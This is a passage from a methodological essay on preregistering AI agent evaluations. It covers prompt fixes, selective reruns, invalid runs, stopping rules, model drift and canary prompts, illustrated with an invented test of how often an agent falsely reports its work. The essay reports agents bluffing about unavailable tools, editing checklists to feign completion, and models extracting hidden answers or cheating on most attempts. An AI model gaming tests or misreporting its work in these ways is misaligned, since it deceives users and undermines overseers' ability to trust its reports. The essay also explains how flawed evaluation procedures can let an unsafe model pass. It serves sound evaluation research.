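4. Does the estimand survive? If it doesn't, the corrected prompt belongs to a new study with its own registration, and its result can't replace the original one.
5. Can they keep the old data and report them? They should save the transcripts before changing anything, have the same grader score them under the same instructions, and publish that result beside the new one. They should not add the two counts together.

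A fix can pass the second question but fail the fourth. A colleague who doesn't know the results might well agree that "confirm that the report is complete" is badly worded, but the new wording would measure something different.

### A tool that does not exist

The system prompt in the invented evaluation tells the agent that it can search an archive of old records. The team removed the search tool from the scaffold during the pilot but forgot to delete that sentence. The checking script missed the error because it read only the task prompts. Someone notices it after the team has run 120 scenarios.

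None of the registered rules applies, since the agent received exactly the text in the plan. The archive no longer exists, so the evaluators can't supply the tool, but no scenario needs it. They delete the sentence and change nothing else. The estimand stays the same, because the plan was meant to measure behaviour in an office where every tool works. The agent gave 9 false accounts in 120 scenarios with the original prompt, and gives 10 in 400 with the corrected one.

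In one version, an engineer finds the fault in the scaffold's error log, which lists calls to an unknown tool. Nobody has graded a run or read a final message yet. The evaluators stop and file an amendment. The Center for Open Science requires researchers to state in every preregistration to what extent the data already exist, so the evaluators disclose the 120 ungraded transcripts. They then run all 400 scenarios with the corrected prompt, including the 120 already run, before grading either set of transcripts.

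Ten false accounts in 400 give an upper bound of about 4.2%, so the model passes and the result is confirmatory. If the true rate were 5%, the corrected test would have produced more than 10 false accounts about 99% of the time. The evaluators don't need fresh scenarios. Nobody knew which of the first 120 had gone wrong, so nobody could have fitted the new prompt to them.

Whoever decides whether to fix the prompt should not know the results so far. An engineer who reads the agent's final messages while looking for errors has in effect seen some of the scores. If the evaluation measures bluffing, even the number of failed tool calls hints at the scores, because an agent that can't use a tool has an opportunity to bluff. The log should therefore leave out the agent's messages, and the run should stop at the first call to an unknown tool.

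The 9 false accounts in 120 scenarios are worth reporting too. They suggest that the agent misreports about 7.5% of the time (90% confidence interval about 4% to 13%) when its instructions list a tool it doesn't have. The registered verdict doesn't cover that situation, but a customer would want to know about it because companies do leave outdated instructions in place.

### The same fault, found after the score

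In the other version, someone breaks the rule against early grading and sees the 9 false accounts. To stay within the limit, the model can give at most 3 more in the remaining 280 scenarios. Even if its true rate were 3%, the chance of that would be only about 3%. The evaluators read the 9 transcripts, find that several mention the archive, delete the same sentence and run all 400 scenarios again. They get the same 10 false accounts.

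They might argue that the prompt was broken regardless of what made them look, and on that point they are right. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, explains that a claim can pass a severe test even if researchers found it by searching the data. A DNA match found by searching a whole database is strong evidence if the test rarely errs, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. Similarly, evaluators who compare the prompt with the scaffold's list of tools are unlikely to be wrong about whether the list includes the archive search.

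But this shows only that the defect exists. The claim that the model's true rate is below 5% has been tested less rigorously, because the evaluators would probably not have read the transcripts closely if they had seen two false accounts instead of nine.

A single restart raises a model's chance of passing only modestly. Suppose the model's true rate of false accounts is 5% with or without the sentence. If the evaluators restart once when they see nine or more false accounts in the first 120 scenarios, its chance of passing rises from 3.6% to 4.1%. If they restart once at five or more, it rises to 5.4%, the most a single restart at this stage can produce. The larger danger is that they will restart repeatedly. If they abandon every run that has four or more false accounts at this stage, with no limit on restarts, the chance reaches 14%.

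These figures also assume that the edit wasn't fitted to the scenarios. After reading nine bad transcripts, an evaluator might be tempted to add "If you could not use a tool, say so", but that would go beyond repairing the prompt. Even the deletion was one of several possible edits, and the evaluators chose it knowing where the agent had gone wrong.

Some statisticians would say the order of events doesn't matter, because they hold that all the evidence is in the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Ten false accounts in 400 are about 24 times as probable if the true rate is 2.5% as they are if it is 5%, whether or not anyone looked at the results early. Mayo (2024), in *Preregistration, promises and pitfalls, continued v2*, objects that this measure doesn't account for how easily a procedure would have produced a misleading result. Mayo is concerned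 with the case at hand as well as the long run, because a researcher who searched for a favourable result has done a poor job of ruling out chance.

Readers on both sides still need the old data, and a report that gave only the corrected result would mislead them. If the deleted sentence made no difference, the old result of 9 in 120 is evidence about the same rate. Treating all the runs as independent then lowers the ratio from 24 to about 0.9, which slightly favours a rate of 5%.

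### Confirming the result on fresh scenarios

Researchers who find something through an unregistered analysis are usually advised to label it exploratory and follow it up in a new study, as *Chapter 22 Pre-registration and Registered Reports* recommends for an unexpected subgroup effect. For the evaluators who saw the score, the 10 in 400 is the exploratory result, and the new study is a run of the corrected prompt on scenarios they haven't used.

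The option that takes the least work is to count only the 280 scenarios that had not yet run when the evaluators found the fault. The model then passes with at most 7 false accounts. If 2 of the 10 false accounts came from the reused scenarios and 8 from the other 280, the upper bound is about 5.1% and the model doesn't pass, although the same 10 were few enough to pass when the scores had stayed sealed. The evaluators must choose this option before they run the corrected prompt, because once they know how the 10 are divided, they can see which choice gives a pass.

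The smaller sample also makes it harder for a good model to pass. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about 60% of the time with 280 scenarios and about 79% with 400. It is usually worth having people who haven't seen the results write another 120 scenarios, since the reserve list holds only 40.

The evaluators may also want to compensate for the extra chance the restart gave the model. Mayo mentions adjusting the error probabilities as an alternative in some cases. Here, the evaluators could lower the limit for the new run from 12 false accounts to 10. A model with a true rate of 5% would then have at most a 4.5% chance of passing across both attempts (3.6% in the first and 0.9% in the second). However, a model with a true rate of 2.5% would pass the new run only about 58% of the time.

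## Rerunning failed or doubtful runs

Runs can go wrong even when the prompt is sound. A server crashes, the agent stops without writing a final message, or the grader returns a verdict the software can't read. Repeating the run is easy and sometimes right. But an agent may behave differently the next time, so every rerun is another chance of a better result. Vaccaro lists retry rules, the handling of refusals and the number of samples among the choices researchers can adjust until they like the outcome.

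### How much identical runs differ

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. At a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% still did.

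Some of these changes came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times to 154 requests, and the grader labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Using three labels instead of two also added changes. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with a changing label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues saw no verdict change when they repeated requests to two models at a temperature of zero, so the amount of variation depends on the model and the setup.

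Agents work over many steps, and an early difference can change what they do later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on 500 software problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), one model attempted 980 web development tasks twice at a temperature of zero and passed 113 of them (11.5%) on only one attempt. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software had reset the environment.

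This variation doesn't bias the invented evaluation, because the evaluation's upper bound already allows for chance in both what the agent does on a single attempt and which scenarios the evaluators wrote. Bias arises when someone chooses which runs get a second attempt.

### What selective reruns do to the rate

Suppose each run independently gives a false account with probability *p*. If the evaluators repeat every run that the grader flagged and keep the second result, a scenario counts against the model only when both runs give false accounts. The measured rate is then *p*², so a true rate of 6% becomes 0.36%. If they repeat half of the flagged runs, the rate is (*p* + *p*²)/2, or about 3.2%. A model with a true rate of 6% should pass the invented evaluation about 0.4% of the time, but it passes about 49% of the time if the evaluators repeat half of its flagged runs.

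This can happen unintentionally. An evaluator who checks the flagged transcripts for technical faults will probably find some, and might have found just as many in the unread ones.

Reruns can also push the rate up. If the evaluators repeat each clean run once and count a false account in either run, a 6% rate becomes 11.6%. That can be a sensible estimand for harmful requests, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Among the requests that a model in Larsen's study had answered at least once, the median request would take an average of two attempts to get compliance. But the plan has to name this estimand in advance.

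The *p*² formula assumes that all scenarios are equally likely to produce a false account. Let *pᵢ* be the chance of a false account in scenario *i*. Repeating all the flagged runs changes the expected rate from the average of *pᵢ* to the average of *pᵢ*², which equals *p*² plus the variance of *pᵢ* across scenarios. If 24 of the 400 scenarios produce a false account every time and the rest never do, the rate is 6% both before and after the reruns. If 12 scenarios always produce one and each of the other 388 does so about 3.1% of the time, the reruns lower the overall rate from 6% to about 3.1%.

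Coding agents fall between these extremes. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. Counting any success in up to five attempts would have raised its score to 52.9%, or to 88% if every problem had been equally hard for it. Stable differences between problems therefore remove much of the bias, but more than 18 points remain. False accounts may recur more or less consistently than these programming successes.

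Evaluators who want a steadier result can repeat every scenario the same number of times and average the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated independent runs and warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues found that they needed about five runs to compare agent configurations reliably. In the invented evaluation, extra money would be better spent on new scenarios, because repeating the old ones doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 400.

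### Sorting the reasons for a rerun

The plan should set a separate rule for each kind of problem, because some problems are unrelated to the agent's behaviour and others are the behaviour being tested.

| Reason | Could it depend on what the agent did? | Rule for the invented evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure failure, such as a provider outage | Seldom, though long runs are more exposed | Rerun the whole batch before grading |
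| No final message | Yes, the agent may have got stuck | Count the run as invalid, without a rerun |
| Refusal | Yes | Score the final message. If a filter removed it, count the run as invalid |
| Unreadable verdict from the grader | Possibly, if the transcript is confusing | Regrade the stored transcript |
| Agent exploited a flaw in the task | Yes | Keep the run and score it |
| Result looks odd | Yes, because the result drew attention | Keep the run and score it |

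Infrastructure failures are the best candidates for a rerun, but even they can be related to the outcome. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that a bug may affect only certain kinds of input, which then get more attempts than the others. Rerunning runs that hit a time limit can also bias the results. Suppose that in one type of scenario the agent finishes quickly and honestly 80% of the time. Otherwise it gets stuck, and half of the stuck runs would end in a false account if allowed to finish, so the rate of false accounts should be 10%. If a time limit cuts off half of the stuck runs and the evaluators restart each of those until an attempt finishes, the measured rate is only 5.6%.

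UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards that retried samples did not have significantly different results. In a study of this size, the check would detect only large differences, because twenty retried runs would contain on average one false account if the rate were 5% and two if it were 10%. It is safer to divide the scenarios into batches beforehand and, after an outage, rerun the entire batch, including the runs that had finished. This prevents a scenario from getting a second attempt merely because its first run was long.

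A missing final message is harder to ignore. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 20 minutes for scientific tasks and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of the configurations, only some of the runs finished, so a rerun will often produce the missing answer. But it won't show what the agent would have told its user in the run that got stuck.

Refusals need a separate rule because both software and evaluators may count them as errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents, has more suitable time and memory limits than the previous version, and most of its remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceeded the permitted length. An evaluator who automatically reran all errors would mostly be giving the model another chance to behave differently. When a model refuses, Inspect by default scores whatever the agent produced. This suits the invented evaluation, since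 an agent that declines a job and tells the user so has reported truthfully.

Evaluators may still want to repeat an odd-looking run to learn how often the behaviour recurs. They can do so if they keep the original result in the count and report the repeats separately.

### Runs in which the agent cheated

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to treat cheating when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). GPT-5.6 Sol had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

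| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures may understate what the model can do honestly, because it might have succeeded without the shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks, and would leave little data for some models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

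CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that evaluators may find and discard cheating runs by hand if they are rare, and should consider automatically marking them as failures if they are common. This is practical, but evaluators learn how common cheating is only by looking at the results, so a preregistration should specify one treatment. For a capability test, marking cheating runs as failures is the better default because it keeps every task in the count.

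In the hypothetical evaluation, cheating may be part of what the test is meant to measure. An agent that edits a checklist to make unfinished work look complete, then tells the user it is done, has given a false account. Excluding that run because the scaffold should have protected the checklist would remove the kind of behaviour the evaluators set out to count.

If they decide the flaw makes the task unusable, they should fix it and rerun every scenario that contains it, including those in which the agent behaved well. Cursor, which develops a coding tool, did this on a larger scale when it blocked the ways agents could look up published solutions, reran two whole benchmarks and compared the new scores with the old ones. On one benchmark, the difference was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much each model had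 gained from access to the solutions.

### Missing runs and the range they leave open

Suppose the grader finds 10 false accounts in 380 valid runs and the other 20 runs are missing. If none of the missing runs would have contained a false account, the rate over all 400 is 2.5%, with an upper confidence bound of about 4.2%. If all of them would have, the rate is 7.5%, with an upper bound of about 10%. The verdict therefore depends on the missing runs, which nobody can score.

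Leaving out the 20 missing runs gives 10 false accounts in 380, with an upper bound of about 4.4%, so the model passes. This assumes that the missing runs resemble the others. If they do, the pass is fairly safe, because the model would still pass with up to two false accounts among the 20, and three or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But if the runs are missing because the agent got stuck, it could easily have misreported in three of them (15%), which would be enough to fail the model.

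Under the registered rule for invalid outputs, the result is therefore no verdict. Knowing why the runs are missing can change that result. Suppose an outage cut off a batch of 12 runs, the grader returned unreadable verdicts on seven others, and the agent reached its step limit in one more. Rerunning the batch adds no false accounts, and regrading the seven transcripts adds one. There are now 11 false accounts and one invalid run, so the model passes even if the invalid run is counted as a false account.

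### Comparing rules for invalid outputs

Thomas and colleagues had models answer with one of two labels. If an output was invalid, for example because it contained no permitted label or more than one, they allowed one rerun with the same prompt and settings before excluding it.

The trigger is good because it doesn't depend on which label the researchers preferred, and the limit of one rerun prevents an open-ended search. Keeping the settings identical also matters, since a higher temperature or a reminder about the format would change the test. The exclusion is riskier. In the food-diary task, the most extreme result came from a setup in which Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the second day in 62.9% of its valid answers. There were 100 pairs of days, and the only count that fits this percentage under the rule is 39 out of 62, so 38 answers were missing. Depending on how those answers would have split,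 the second day's share could be anywhere from 39% to 77%. That range includes the correct figure of about 50%, yet the study counted this setup as producing a false effect.

Inspect instead handles a failed output according to which model produced it. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrongly formatted answer from the tested model normally counts as incorrect, while an unreadable verdict from a grading model is excluded from the score. In the manual's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 50% because only the first two samples count. If the error had occurred while the agent was working, and the software had scored the agent's partial work as incorrect, the accuracy would have been about 33%.

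| Rule | Invalid output from the tested model | Unreadable verdict from the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas and colleagues | Rerun once, then exclude | Does not arise, since software reads the labels |
| Inspect's usual settings | Count as incorrect | Leave out of the score |
| The invented plan | Keep as invalid, and give a verdict only if these runs can't change it | Regrade, then treat as invalid if there is still no verdict |

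Inspect's distinction is useful, but its default values suit capability tests. By default, Inspect scores both incorrect and missing answers as zero. If the invented evaluation scored a false account as one and an honest account as zero, this default would count an agent that wrote nothing as honest.

### When to regrade instead

If the transcript is sound and only the verdict is in doubt, evaluators should regrade the existing transcript without rerunning the agent. They need to check how their software handles scoring errors. UK AISI notes that Inspect's option for retrying errors can rerun the whole sample after a scoring error, including the tested model's output. If the connection to the grader drops, a retry could therefore replace the model's false account with an honest one.

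Evaluators can also use stored transcripts to answer new questions about old runs. CAISI used a model to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case that it reported. Larsen had a second grader label all 70,080 responses. The two graders agreed on 89.1% of the responses from the two models they had both covered. For one of those models, Llama 3.1, the share of requests whose label changed was 32% under the first grader and 27% under the second. New runs of the model could not have isolated this difference.

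Regrading only the flagged transcripts biases the result, just as selective reruns do. Suppose the agent gave 15 false accounts, and the grader raises no false alarms but misses 10% of false accounts. Grading all the transcripts once flags 13.5 on average, which is usually a fail. Regrading only the flagged ones leaves about 12, and a model with 12 or fewer passes. The evaluators should therefore regrade all 400 transcripts or check a random sample, as the registered rule for an unreliable grader requires. They can regrade transcripts with unreadable verdicts separately, because no verdict could have influenced the choice to regrade them.

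Regrading can't fix a run in which the agent received the wrong input. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues) describes how an input longer than the model can process is cut off at the end, and the missing part may contain critical information. The run can still appear to finish normally. A script can find these cases by comparing the length of each input with the model's limit, and the evaluators can then repair and rerun all of them without reading what the agent wrote.

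### Stopping early and adding scenarios

Optional stopping means ending or extending data collection because of the results so far. Suppose the evaluators calculate the upper bound after every 100 scenarios, up to 400, and stop as soon as it falls below 5%. The model would pass with at most one false account in 100 scenarios, four in 200, eight in 300 or 12 in 400. If its true rate is 5%, it has about an 8.4% chance of passing at one of these checks, compared with 3.6% if the evaluators check only after all 400. If they kept adding scenarios without limit, a model with that rate would eventually pass.

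A single extension does less harm. If a run fails narrowly, with 13 to 16 false accounts, and the evaluators then run 100 more scenarios and accept up to 16 false accounts in 500, the chance rises to about 4.9%. But readers can't be sure the evaluators would have stopped there unless the plan limited them to one extension.

The simplest remedy is a fixed sample size. The invented plan has one, and it removes the temptation to stop early by banning grading until all 400 runs are complete. If runs are expensive, the plan can include an interim check with a stricter limit. For example, the evaluators could put the scenarios in random order and let the model pass early if the first 200 runs contain at most two false accounts. Otherwise, they would continue to 400 and apply the usual limit of 12. The interim check adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a model with a true rate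 of 5% will pass. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass after 200 runs about two-thirds of the time.

Someone outside the team should count the false accounts at the interim look and tell the evaluators only whether to continue. That person could also stop the evaluation at the thirteenth false account without affecting the verdict, because more runs can't reduce the count. But stopping there would tend to make the observed rate too high, so the evaluators should not report it as an estimate of how often the agent misleads its users. UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists a feature that can end tasks early based on previous scores, and a team that uses it should register the exact stopping rule.

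## When the model is updated or withdrawn during the study

The provider controls how long the model stays available and whether it changes during data collection. Under the invented plan, evaluators register one snapshot and stop the study if a response carries a different identifier. This rule detects a change only if the provider gives the changed model a new identifier.

### How a model can change

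Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. For example, OpenAI offered developers the model behind ChatGPT under the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It ran 14 conversations through this alias in October 2025 and compared them with August results from SpiralBench, a public benchmark, for the same opening prompts. Harmful behaviours such as flattery outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones dominated by a similar margin in October. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method could in principle explain the reversal, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both.

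Registering a dated snapshot avoids this problem, yet many researchers don't report one. In 53 of the 72 security papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, the details were too vague to identify the model, and none of the 53 discussed this. Evertz and colleagues also repeated a hate speech detection experiment whose original report named the model only as GPT-4. One GPT-4 snapshot detected 82% of the hateful posts and another detected 41%.

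Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. The provider can change the hardware, the software that runs the model, the system prompt it adds, or the filters that block some inputs and outputs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints (addresses through which providers offer a model) over more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first piece of its answer. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints.

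That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At this average rate, an endpoint has about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week evaluation and about a 13% chance during a two-month one. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at one provider to zero at three others, and small changes probably went undetected because the threshold for flagging them was strict. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so evaluators may never learn what happened.

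Silent changes can matter for safety. Evertz and colleagues found that heavily compressed versions of open models appeared more vulnerable to attacks meant to extract a secret. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault like this doesn't divide results cleanly into before and after, because only some requests reach the faulty servers.

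A change of settings can also alter a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed to behave no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened as the harmful share grew. If a provider shortened the default reasoning halfway through a study, the second half could therefore reveal tendencies that did not show in the first. Evaluators should set the amount of reasoning themselves where they can, and register it.

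Before release, the developer is often still training the model and may send evaluators a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Public previews can also change. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things, and Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the test. They ran three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same topics and reported each separately. On some topics, including physical violence, the latest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

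The researchers credit this improvement partly to their own work. The improvement benefits users, but it complicates the statistics. If a developer replaces a checkpoint because of early results, the timing of the change depends on those results, so evaluators can't treat it as random.

### What providers promise

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, but says retirement dates may differ on cloud platforms. It tentatively lists some current models as retiring no sooner than 1 September 2027.

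OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced shutdown date) or shut down. Its recent notice periods have varied. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 20 July 2026 that it would remove a group of older audio models six months later, on 20 January 2027. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that users of the alias chatgpt-4o-latest got about three months' notice.

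A two-week evaluation fits easily within these periods, but extra runs requested by a reviewer four months later may not. Evaluators should check the retirement date before the freeze point and save every transcript, since they may be unable to produce another. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to offer those models again one day, but evaluators can't use them for reruns in the meantime.

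In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 and three other dated snapshots will shut down on 10 December 2026, and asks whether the alias gpt-5-mini will keep working. Evaluators might switch to the alias to keep their code running, but they would then be testing whatever model the alias points to.

If the grader is a model, it can also be withdrawn. The evaluators should then have its replacement score every stored transcript, including those already scored. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases largely cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. They don't cancel when different graders score the two halves of a study.

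### ChatGPT's drift in 2023

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks.

| Measure | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | GPT-4 | 84% | 51% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question | GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
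| Directly answers a sensitive question | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| Answers it when the prompt includes a known jailbreak | GPT-4 | 78% | 31% |
| Answers it when the prompt includes a known jailbreak | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as submitted | GPT-4 | 52% | 10% |

After OpenAI updated both models, one became more cautious on sensitive questions and the other less cautious, so evaluators could not have guessed the direction just from knowing about the updates. Many of the changes also did not show up in the total scores. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12% of its answers changed.

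The share of working code fell mostly because the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that made them fail. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of those from March. A scoring rule that worked for the old version can score the new one incorrectly, so evaluators should compare the rate of invalid outputs before and after any update.

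Chen and colleagues compared two labelled snapshots, so their study shows how much can change between two versions that many people would have called by the same name, not that a fixed snapshot drifts. They also ran the same version twice, a check that later studies often lack. GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed on 27% of the questions between March and June, but on only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Kaplan calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test, and uses it to measure how much apparent drift is noise.

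### A change after 250 scenarios

Suppose the invented evaluation finishes all 400 runs, and every response carries the registered identifier. Before anyone grades the transcripts, an evaluator reads the provider's public changelog and finds that the provider redirected that identifier to a newer version after the 250th run. In a real case, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected a change at one endpoint that matched an entry in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

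| Runs | False accounts | Rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 6 of 250 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| New version | 12 of 150 | 8.0% | about 13% |
| Pooled | 18 of 400 | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The pooled rate of 4.5% describes neither version. Pooling makes the old version fail, even though its own upper bound is below 5%, and makes the new version look much safer than it is.

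The pooled rate also depends on when the provider switched models. With the same two underlying rates, a switch after 100 scenarios would give about 26 false accounts, and a switch after 350 would give about 12, which is few enough to pass. In the second case, the evaluators would approve a model that misreports 8% of the time because its predecessor misreported less often.

Separating the results helps only if the two groups of scenarios are alike. Suppose the evaluators ran the scenarios in the order they wrote them, and the last 150 were long tasks that lead any version to give more false accounts. The counts could then be 6 and 12 even if the update had no effect. The old version's 2.4% would also mislead, because it would cover only the shorter tasks.

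If the evaluators shuffle the scenarios before the first run, every scenario has the same chance of running before the change. If the versions did not differ, the evaluators would expect about 11 of the 18 false accounts to come from the old version and 7 from the new one. The new version would have 12 or more only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for such a split. When the scenarios cover eight types of task, shuffling them in blocks of eight, with one of each type, is better still because it gives every stretch of the study nearly the same mix. The evaluators should register the shuffled order with the rest of the plan.

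### Stopping, restarting or running both versions

The evaluators can report the old version alone, complete the test on the new version, or run both on the same scenarios. They should choose before grading. Otherwise, if they learn that the old version gave 6 false accounts in 250, they could choose to report that version alone because it would look safe.

| Option | Extra runs | What it gives | Main cost |
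| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop and report the old version | None | An estimate from 250 scenarios | The version may no longer be in use |
| Restart on the new version | 250, or 400 if anyone has seen scores | A verdict on the version now in use | Time and money |
| Run both on all 400 scenarios | 400 | A verdict on each, and a direct comparison | The old version must still be available |

If the evaluators stop, they can't reach a verdict under the registered rules because 150 scenarios are missing. They could have registered a rule for this case. With 250 scenarios, the upper bound stays below 5% if there are at most 6 false accounts, and a model with a true rate of 5% would meet that limit only 3.1% of the time. But a good model with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about 57% of the time, compared with 79% for the full set. Such a rule also assumes that the provider's reason for the change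 was unrelated to the results.

If nobody has seen any scores, restarting takes only 250 more runs, because the new version has already completed the other 150 under the registered prompts. The evaluators file an amendment that names the new version, run that version on the remaining scenarios and then grade everything. Restarting is usually the best choice for a decision about release, because it tests the version that people will use.

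It also lets the evaluators compare the two versions with little extra work. Because they kept the old version's transcripts, they have results from both versions on the same 250 scenarios, even if the provider has since withdrawn the old one. Suppose the new version gives 17 false accounts in those 250 scenarios, which brings its total to 29 in 400, a clear fail. The old version also gave a false account in 4 of those 17 scenarios, so only the new version misreported in 13, while only the old one did in 2 others. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this unfavorable to the new version would occur about 0.4% of the time. Comparing the totals of 17 and 6 without matching the scenarios gives weaker evidence, with a probability of about 1.5%.

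If researchers also ran the old version on the last 150 scenarios, they would have a complete result for it. The time to do this is during the notice period before the model is retired, when they can also run some scenarios twice on the old version as a null test.

A comparison that finds no difference needs as much care. If the new version had given 4 false accounts in 150 (2.7%), its true rate could still have been three or four points higher than the old version's, because there were so few cases, and pooling the results might have been a mistake. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan's experiments also suggest checking each kind of behaviour separately, because a score averaged over seven kinds did not change even though two of them clearly had.

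Evaluators who receive a series of checkpoints before release should report the result for each. Each checkpoint is another chance to pass, and reporting only the last one would hide the earlier attempts.

### Canary prompts

A canary prompt is a fixed prompt that evaluators send at intervals to check whether the model has changed. It is unrelated to the behaviour under test, so anyone can read the answers without learning how the model scored.

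*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a fixed set of prompts repeatedly, for a total of 800 short requests, and converts the answers into lists of numbers. It measures the distance between the new answers and an earlier set, then repeatedly shuffles the two sets together to see how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. In controlled tests, the system detected a switch to a different model, a newer version, different serving software or a compressed model at the next hourly check. Detecting a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

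They also used it on live services. In November 2025, nearly every check of the open model Kimi K2 at one hosting company indicated a change, while the developer's own endpoint stayed stable. A second host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues need far fewer requests. They search for very short prompts for which the first word of the model's response varies between two options, even at a temperature of zero. The two words are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model is enough to shift how often each appears. They sample five such prompts 50 times each as a reference, and each later check takes only three samples per prompt. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The method can't be used on about a fifth of the endpoints they searched, which had no suitable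 prompt, and evaluators have to find new prompts for each model.

In the invented evaluation, the team could run the canaries before the first scenario and after every 50. If the check after scenario 250 is normal and the one after 300 signals a change, the team knows the model changed somewhere in between. They can't assign those 50 runs to either version, so more frequent checks would save data. They also need a strict threshold. Eight checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 34% of the time, compared with about 4% at the 0.5% level.

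An alarm shows that something changed, but the change may not affect safety. The most sensitive methods can detect a single step of further training, which might have no effect on how the agent reports its work. The plan should specify how evaluators should respond to an alarm. For example, they could pause, repeat the check, ask the provider, and treat the model as a new version if the alarm persists.

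Unchanged canary answers are also weaker evidence of an unchanged model than they seem. A safety filter that acts only on dangerous requests will not affect the answer to the prompt "x". Evaluators who worry about filters should include a few canaries that the model only just answers or only just refuses. A provider could also recognise the canaries and send them to an unchanged copy of the model, although Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this could create inconsistencies that others could detect.

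### Registering a study for the next model

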